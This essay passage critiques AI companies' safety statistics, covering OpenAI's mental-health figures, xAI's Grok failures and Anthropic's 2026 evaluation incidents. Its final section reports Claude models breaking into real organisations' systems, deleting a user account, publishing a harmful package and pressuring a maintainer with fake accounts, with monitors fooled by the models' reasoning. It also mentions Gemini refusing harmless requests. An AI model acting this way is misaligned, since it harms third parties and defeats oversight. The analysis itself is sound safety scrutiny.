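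The numerator is also broad. OpenAI counted answers that "do not fully comply with desired behavior", which could include a reply that omits a helpline and one that encourages suicide. If the mild failures fell by 70% and the worst ones didn't fall at all, the overall reduction could still be about 65%.

The comparisons themselves changed from one test to the next:

| Test | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
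|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from real use | GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% fewer bad answers | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% fewer bad answers | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Automated hard tests | Previous GPT-5 | Good answers up from 27% to 92% | Up from 77% to 91% | Up from 50% to 97% |

GPT-4o was the older model, and OpenAI had withdrawn an April version of it for flattering users. The tests in the first two rows are probably not comparable, because they used different conversations and graders. If they were comparable, the August GPT-5 would have given about 1.7 times as many bad answers about psychosis and mania as GPT-4o. Readers can't tell from these figures whether switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August made ChatGPT safer for people in distress.

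OpenAI credited the 65% reduction in the row on suicide and self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model. It had also begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so some of the improvement may have come from changing which model answered.

### Hard tests and clinicians who disagreed

OpenAI got the scores of 91% to 97% by testing ChatGPT on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. It wrote that the error rates did not represent average use, and ChatGPT may do much better than 91% on ordinary conversations about suicide. The scores are easy to mistake for ChatGPT's usual success rate because they are the only absolute results in the post that cover all three problems.

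Testing on hard cases can also exaggerate improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10% of conversations. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model will score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's selection was presumably less extreme, since the August model scored 27% on the mental health test, but it could explain some of the rise to 92%. The estimates from real use avoid this problem, which is another reason to want their absolute rates.

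OpenAI also described these scores in two ways. In the post, 92% is the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour. In the addendum, what appears to be the same result (0.926) is the share that did not contain content OpenAI's policies disallow. The second is a weaker claim, because an answer can avoid disallowed content and still be cold or unhelpful. The self-harm figures don't match. Scores rose from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890 on the addendum's two tests, while the post gives a rise from 77% to 91%. The post's figures may come from a third test, but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

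OpenAI reported "over 95% reliability" on another set of hard cases involving long conversations, in which chatbots tend to perform worse. It did not specify whether this meant that over 95% of replies were good or that over 95% of conversations had no bad replies. If 95% of replies are good and failures are independent, a 20-reply conversation has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

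As a check on the automated grading, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time, and two people who each approved a random 80% of replies would agree on 68%. OpenAI called the agreement "fair" and acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree about the best response.

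In one of OpenAI's examples of a good reply, a user writes that they like talking to AI more than to people. ChatGPT encourages them to value human company, then ends by asking what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Platformer objected that this invites a dependent user to keep chatting and compliment the chatbot. Some clinicians might share that objection, while others might think the question helps the user understand what they are missing elsewhere.

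Outsiders can publish absolute rates if they set the questions in advance. 404 Media quotes a study in which ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions about suicide and 73% of low-risk ones. Those rates don't describe real use either, and a direct answer isn't always bad, but another researcher could repeat the test on a later model to see whether the rates change.

### What went wrong in retelling

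heise online's *ChatGPT* made several of the mistakes that the post's mixture of denominators invites. It reported that 0.15% of weekly conversations concerned suicide and self-harm, when OpenAI had given a share of users. If 10,000 users hold ten conversations each and 15 of them have one conversation about suicide, the share of users is 0.15% but the share of conversations is 0.015%. The article then took 0.15% of 800 million users and called the result 1.2 million conversations.

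Heise online also inferred from a reduction of 65% to 80% that more than 20% of answers still fell short, which would follow only if every answer had been bad before. It treated the 27% and 92% from the hard test as the shares of real conversations that ChatGPT handled well. The English article is a translation from German made with "technical assistance", which may have introduced some of the errors. But heise online noticed that the comparison model had changed and that OpenAI had not explained why.

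EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* repeated Wired's total of about 2.4 million people who were possibly expressing suicidal thoughts or putting ChatGPT before their relationships, school or work. This total adds two groups of 1.2 million that may overlap, so the true number could be between 1.2 million and 2.4 million. Wired replaced the total with separate figures on 28 October and noted the change, but EMARKETER's article still includes it.

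Other errors were tenfold. To Vima put psychosis or mania at 0.7% of users instead of 0.07%, beside a roughly correct figure of 600,000 people. In the journal review *AI in Psychotherapy*, Neacșu (2026) started from 2.4 billion messages a week and calculated that 2.4 million showed signs of psychosis or mania and 12 million of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's percentages would give 240,000 and 1.2 million. The starting figure also looks wrong, since it implies fewer than three messages per user each week. If ChatGPT handles 2.4 billion messages a day, the correct weekly totals are about 1.7 million and 8.4 million, and the two mistakes partly cancel out.

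Mengesha and colleagues made the most consequential error, because it affects their estimate that chatbots responded badly in 4 million US conversations about self-harm in 2025. They assumed that 60% of ChatGPT's responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. They based these rates on OpenAI's results for challenging conversations, which OpenAI had said do not represent average use. The estimate is therefore probably much too high. (Their use of 0.15% for the share of users in distress pushes the other way, since it leaves out people who only hint at suicidal thoughts.)

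The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported the figures accurately. It kept the three groups separate, presented the high scores as test results, and repeated the warning about overlap.

### A fair base rate

As OpenAI wrote, emotional distress exists in every society, so some of ChatGPT's many users will surely experience it. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, whose figures Platformer cites, reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is far lower, which makes ChatGPT's users look unusually healthy.

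The comparison is unfair, though. The American figure counts young Americans who had serious thoughts of suicide over a year. OpenAI counted ChatGPT users of many ages around the world who revealed a possible plan or intent to the chatbot in one week. A fair base rate would cover one week and come from people of similar ages and countries who confide similar things to another service. Data from a rival chatbot would be ideal, but Mengesha and colleagues note that as of May 2026 Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini.

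Even a perfect comparison group would not show whether ChatGPT harms its users. If distress were more common among users, ChatGPT might be causing the distress, or people in distress might be seeking out the chatbot. EMARKETER cites a survey of 499 American chatbot users with ongoing mental health conditions, in which 49% used chatbots for mental health support. If distress were equally common in both groups, ChatGPT might still be making some people worse and others better. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to follow similar people in distress who received different kinds of answers.

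Base rates also limit what a list of deaths can prove. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. At that rate, more than 2,000 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide each week. Some of ChatGPT's users would therefore die soon after talking to it even if it had no influence on them. In an individual case, the conversation is much better evidence, because it shows whether the chatbot argued against the person's plans or helped with them.

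In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had, according to the notes, made their psychosis worse. They write that this "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance means little because they counted patients whose chatbot use seemed harmful over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users and messages that showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, whatever the cause.

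Their comparison between patients is more informative. Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients (18%) whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. The chatbot appeared to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and seemed to trigger new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. These findings suggest that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable, although the study can't establish that chatbots caused the deterioration. It probably also missed cases, because doctors can't record chatbot use they don't know about.

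*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm submitted to a survey. In 32% of the reports, the person affected had a history of mental illness, and 45% described a suspected new illness. Because people chose whether to report, these shares are weak evidence about chatbot users in general, but they cast doubt on the assumption that only people who were already ill come to harm.

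### Adler's objection and OpenAI's later updates

Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, published his article the day after the company's post. He was responding to Altman's announcement on 14 October that OpenAI had "mitigated" mental health problems involving ChatGPT and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler called the new statistics a small step, but objected that OpenAI gave no earlier figures to show whether things had improved. He wanted regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety issues.

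His objection is right about the number of users in distress, since OpenAI gave no earlier figure for it. It is less right about ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI did compare with those from August. OpenAI may not have had figures from the spring, because in April it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. But it must have examined conversations from August to estimate the 65% reduction, so it could probably have estimated how many users were in distress that month.

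Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier warning by Adler that AI companies are more likely to publish material that makes them look good. The October post only partly fits that description. OpenAI put the 65% to 80% reduction at the top, but it also published figures that imply more than a million users with suicidal plans, which a company concerned only with its image would be unlikely to do.

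Altman had already defended the erotica announcement against criticism, saying it was an example of "allowing more user freedom for adults" and not a retreat from mental health safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also said it was building a system to predict whether users were under 18. Neither statement addressed Adler's later request for evidence that the risks had fallen.

OpenAI kept its promise from the October post to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. The system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI's next model, included the new tests, with the same warning that error rates do not represent average use. This made later models easier to compare on the tests but did not update the estimates for real users.

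OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of 900 million weekly users and announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, but it gave no new rates. At the October rates, 900 million users would include 630,000 with possible psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning, though the rates may have changed since then.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, again reported relative improvements without giving the starting rates. On difficult tests with long conversations, ChatGPT's "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

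If these figures mean that the share of safe responses rose by those percentages, readers can learn more from them than from the October reductions. A share can't exceed 100%, so one that rises by half must have started at 67% or less. ChatGPT would then have failed at least a third of the long-conversation test on suicide and self-harm before the update, seven months after OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a different set of long conversations. Both results could be accurate, because the May test used conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually. Anyone who took the 95% as a general measure of ChatGPT's safety in long conversations would have been badly misled.

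### The lawsuits

AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI* reports that two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed most of the first wave of lawsuits in November 2025, just after the October post. The number of lawsuits therefore depends on how lawyers organise as well as on how many people come to harm.

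A San Francisco judge ordered coordination of the California cases on 30 January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, including the Raines' and one over a murder-suicide, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), temporarily left out one case, which may explain the difference. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves.

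OpenAI responded in its February update that initial filings often leave out important facts, and asked people to reserve judgement. It also promised to handle the cases with care and seek only relevant information. According to Platformer, it had earlier asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial, along with any eulogies, photographs and videos. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

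The litigation grew during 2026. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Ethan Schulman, the judge overseeing the coordinated cases, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states filed separately but used the same outside counsel, and that their complaints share long identical passages. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to the complaint, had no history of mental health problems. The plaintiffs in the other two say that ChatGPT caused their psychosis and that they are now recovering.

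Like the German case over AI Overviews, these lawsuits depend largely on particular answers. But the plaintiffs also allege that the product was defective, and for that claim they may want to know how often ChatGPT gave bad answers to people in distress. The coordinated cases share a process for obtaining evidence from OpenAI. This could reveal the absolute rates missing from the October post, though the court might not make them public.

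## xAI's Grok: explanations without rates, and estimates made by outsiders

OpenAI published relative rates but left out the absolute ones. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no rates at all when its chatbot Grok failed in public in May 2025, July 2025 and January 2026. Outsiders could do some counting themselves, because anyone can question Grok's account on X, the social network xAI owns, and the replies are public.

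### South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics and received them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

xAI posted an explanation the next day. At about 3:15 that morning, it wrote, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, which told the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat found the post "far from precise" about the culprit and the technical details. xAI also gave no end time, though 404 Media puts the episode at a few hours. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for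 an incident that February.

The company promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. It is unclear what became of the monitoring team. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time staff, although xAI may have counted the monitors separately.

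SpaceDaily reports that Grok's account began deleting the South Africa replies after the backlash, so anyone who wanted to count them had to do so quickly.

### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

Two months later Grok posted antisemitic tropes and praise of Hitler. This time xAI's explanation was much more precise. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added some discarded instructions to those Grok received, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it found the cause by running "multiple ablations", which are tests that remove one part at a time to see whether the behaviour stops (quoted in Willison, 2025). It blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

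xAI wrote that it had noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. that day, so the faulty update ran for at least three hours after the company knew about the problem. KEYT adds that when xAI froze Grok's public account, users could still chat with it privately.

Because xAI quoted the three instructions, other people could test them on a model. But it did not publish the results of its own tests, such as how often each instruction produced a hateful reply. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI put a new system prompt on GitHub. xAI had used the same remedy in May, and the July fault shows its limits. If an update to other code can add instructions to a prompt, someone who reads every published version may still not know what the live chatbot receives.

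xAI blamed Grok's instructions in its explanation on 12 July, but Musk blamed the underlying model the same day. According to Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both may be partly right, since an instruction to match a hateful user's tone will do the most damage in a model that has learned a lot of hateful text. If so, deleting the instructions would remove one trigger but leave the tendency in place. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). xAI had published no rate in July, so readers could not tell whether such posts had become rarer since.

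### When a cause is more useful than a rate

Google had also explained a fault without saying how often it occurred. In February 2024 its Gemini chatbot drew people of varied ethnicity in scenes where that made no sense, and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, admitted that the feature had "missed the mark" and said Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. Google's efforts to show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become more cautious over time.

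Few readers needed a percentage here. They could tell from the causes which requests would go wrong, and nobody had to decide how far to trust the feature because it was switched off. Three months later, Google reported fewer than one violation in 7 million queries for AI Overviews. A figure like that would have made the explanation of Grok's failure worse.

xAI could say much the same about its two faults of 2025. A system prompt applies to every reply, so everyone who used Grok's account during those hours was exposed. An average could easily have hidden this. If a third of Grok's replies had been hateful for 16 hours, they would have made up only 0.7% of a month's replies. The start time and the duration are more informative, and they can't mislead in that way.

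This defence works for faults that start and end at known times and affect everyone alike. The images that Grok made around January 2026 were different because each one could harm a particular person, so the number of images and the number of people in them mattered a great deal.

### Images of real people, January 2026

In late December 2025 X let its users ask Grok to alter photos, including photos of other people. Many asked it to undress women and children, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

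By 3 January a post had appeared on Grok's account with an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of an urgent fix. The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* attributes the post to xAI, while *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes it to the chatbot. The account also publishes Grok's automatic replies, so readers could not be sure that anyone at the company had written the post.

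On 8 January X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X promised to remove nonconsensual nudity and sexual images of children, and to block new images of real people in bikinis where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website.

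X and xAI did not say how many images Grok had made, how many people were in them or how many posts X had removed. X's head of product came closest to giving a statistic when he wrote on 6 January that engagement on X had reached a record high, but he did not mention the images.

### Testing the estimate of three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, published its own estimate on 22 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok's account had posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results:

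| | In the sample of 20,000 | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of adults and children | 12,995 | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 23,338 |

The arithmetic is right, since each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X and multiplying both counts by 231.07 gives both totals. The figure of 4.6 million also looks sound, because adding two days at the earlier, slower pace to the *Times*'s nine-day count gives about 4.5 million. However, both organisations may have relied on similar data from X.

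Random sampling adds little uncertainty to the larger total, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.97 million to 3.03 million. The estimated number of images of children is less certain, with an interval of about 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on only 101 cases. Printing either total to the last digit suggests more precision than the sample supports.

Mistakes by the classifier matter more for the larger total. CCDH reported that the classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95%. If that score holds for the images in the sample, correcting for both would leave the total between about 2.7 million and about 3.3 million.

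Estimates for rare categories are easier to get wrong. With a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, about 20 of the 101 images would be false alarms. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", which may mean that people checked the images that the AI tool had flagged. That would remove false alarms but not find images of children that the tool had missed.

The definition is a bigger source of doubt than the sampling. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate altered photos of real people from invented ones. It also could not tell who had consented, according to an *Independent* report carried by Newswav. Musk's picture of himself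 in a bikini would have met the definition. Three million is a fair estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted, but it is still unknown how many of them violated someone's consent.

### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers published shares that seem to disagree with CCDH's:

| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% |
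| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics, a research group | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |
| *New York Times* | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |

Three of the four estimates nearly agree when limited to women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, and 81% of 53% is 43%. The *Independent* reports that CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, also about 43% of 4.6 million. The *Times* used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and called its 41% estimate conservative. The dates and definitions differ, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that CCDH's total is higher mainly because it includes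 men.

Counts per minute differ far more. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) puts Oh's count for one day at about 6,700 an hour, or 112 a minute. Indicator cites a "conservative" estimate of roughly one a minute from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content. Copyleaks counted only images it considered nonconsensual, and only in the stream it was watching on 31 December.

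News reports often dropped CCDH's qualifications. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) described three million images "of women and children", leaving out the men. MLex's headline, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), called them all deepfakes, which normally means fakes of real people. By December, Vergnolle wrote of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. CCDH had estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children and met its own definition of sexualized, which includes swimwear and is not a legal test. Sampling error alone could put the true number nearer 19,000. But CCDH's estimate covered only public posts, and people were also making sexual images privately in Grok's app, so Grok's total could be much higher.

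CCDH made choices that suited its campaign. It studied the 11 days that included the surge, used a broad definition, and publicised the striking average of one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds. But it also published its sample size, definition and limits, so outsiders can test its estimate. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a court dismissed the case, though an appeal was pending in January. X and xAI did not respond when the *Times* asked about the new estimates. xAI could have corrected any exaggeration more easily than anyone else, because it has the prompts and could count how many images were edits of uploaded photos.

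CCDH also found that 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January. Some images stayed online at a direct web address after their posts were deleted. Readers could not have learned this from X's promise to remove such material.

### What regulators have found

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom ruled in February that its powers didn't cover xAI itself, and its researchers then tested Grok on X from their own accounts in February and March. Tests like these could produce an independent failure rate, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, doesn't include one. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not found a breach. Separately, it found that some accounts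 without a verified age could see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem.

Canada's privacy commissioner went further in June and concluded that Grok had violated privacy law by enabling nonconsensual deepfakes (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports to the EU and found that none assessed Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

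Later tests suggest that the January changes were incomplete. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented. The tests show that the failure continued, but not whether it had become less common.

Democrats on the US House Energy and Commerce Committee say they asked Musk to provide the missing counts by 5 March, stating how many images the editing feature had created and how many X had removed.

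On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now runs Grok, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In January the explanation had been lapses in safeguards, but SpaceXSI now puts most of the blame on users. Many of those users had simply typed a request, which Grok carried out. SpaceXSI says it acted promptly, but X announced its block on sexualized image edits at least 11 days after the post that admitted the lapses.

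## AI agents that acted on real systems in 2026: counts that were later revised

Users requested Grok's sexualised images, but in 2026 AI agents also broke into companies' computer systems and submitted forms on government websites without any customer asking them to. Most of these incidents happened while AI developers or a government institute were testing the agents, or while developers were using them internally. The organisations involved published their first accounts quickly and later had to correct some of them. The corrections greatly changed the explanation for the incidents and slightly changed their number.

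### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports the results of that search.

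Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, each one attempt by a model at a test, and found three incidents involving six runs. In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. Claude looked for the data on the real internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

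The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. They ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test, and alignment is whether the model reliably acts as people intend. The distinction matters to anyone who uses Claude because closing the connection fixes a configuration mistake, but a model that disregards the harm it may do could cause trouble elsewhere. Anthropic argued that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything it reached was part of a simulation. Among its reasons for "cautious optimism", Anthropic said that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target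 was real.

The same day, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) relayed the explanation about a misunderstanding, so many readers probably read that explanation first.

Nobody seems to have known about the intrusions before the search. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions). On 22 July, the company would have counted zero such incidents. The rule of three, applied to zero incidents in 141,006 runs, would have put the rate below one in 47,000, which is half the rate Anthropic found a few days later.

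### What changed by September

The August post already put part of the blame on the models. On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which revised the July account in several ways:

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Earliest incident | April | January |
| Records searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
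| Main explanation | Misconfigured tests | Misconfigured tests, biased reasoning and recklessness |

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs for its July search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

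Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, and no others "of similar or worse severity".

Finding all four again is only weak evidence of good recall. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than an unknown fifth. The September assessment gives another reason to worry about automated review. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed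 the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but a similar one with less conspicuous results might be harder to spot.

Anthropic also revised its account of the damage. In July it had written that Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It now added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted a user's account. Another correction made the harm look smaller. Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and Anthropic now believed that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them.

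### What Claude believed

The most important correction was to Anthropic's claims about Claude's beliefs. Anthropic had inferred these beliefs from Claude's written reasoning, where Claude often called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

By then Anthropic had taken the information Mythos 5 received during the incident and shown it piece by piece, without the context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning only three times, for about 1% of its actions.

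The researchers also replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, and in some replays they added evidence that the internet was real. The evidence raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took harmful steps in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. If its belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have made harmful steps less common.

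Believing that the target was on the public internet may still have affected what Mythos 5 did, because it always abandoned that route when the researchers inserted a line stating this outright. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone, and it warns that edited replays can't reproduce the original conditions exactly. The experiments undermine the July explanation because they show that Claude's reasoning was a poor guide to why it acted, but they don't show that Claude was lying in that reasoning.

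Anthropic had based its optimism partly on the research model's decision to stop its attack. When the company later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. In July Anthropic had warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison of models, but it had still listed the stop among its main points.

But the operational explanation was partly right. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. The fourth incident supports this view best. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

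### From one in 23,500 to 82%

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, even though the number of known incidents had risen and no model had become safer. The rate fell only because the total now included transcripts in which such an incident was very unlikely.

Even the rate of one in 23,500 is weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity to do harm. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in July Anthropic did not say how many had an open connection. The rate among runs with an open connection would be 0.3% if there were 2,000 of them and 6% if there were 100. A run is also a much larger unit than a chat message, since each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

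The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that models took unsanctioned actions against real people during cybersecurity tests in July (AISI, 2026). In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the cyber safeguards were off, so the opportunity for such actions was always there. The paper reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

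Nine in 43 is 21%, almost 5,000 times the July rate. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 11% to 35%, and it would be wider if the runs were not independent. (OpenAI's agents also took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, according to Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. If any of the 43 runs used those agents, Mythos 5's own rate was higher.)

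Anthropic got a still higher figure when it simulated the situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs of a capture-the-flag task.

| Result | What it counts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 141,006 runs | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Several models and many tests, with an unknown number of open connections |
| 9 of 43 runs | Unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations | AISI's tests, with internet access on |
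| 82% of 150 runs | At least one severely harmful action | Simulated internet, and no solution within the rules |

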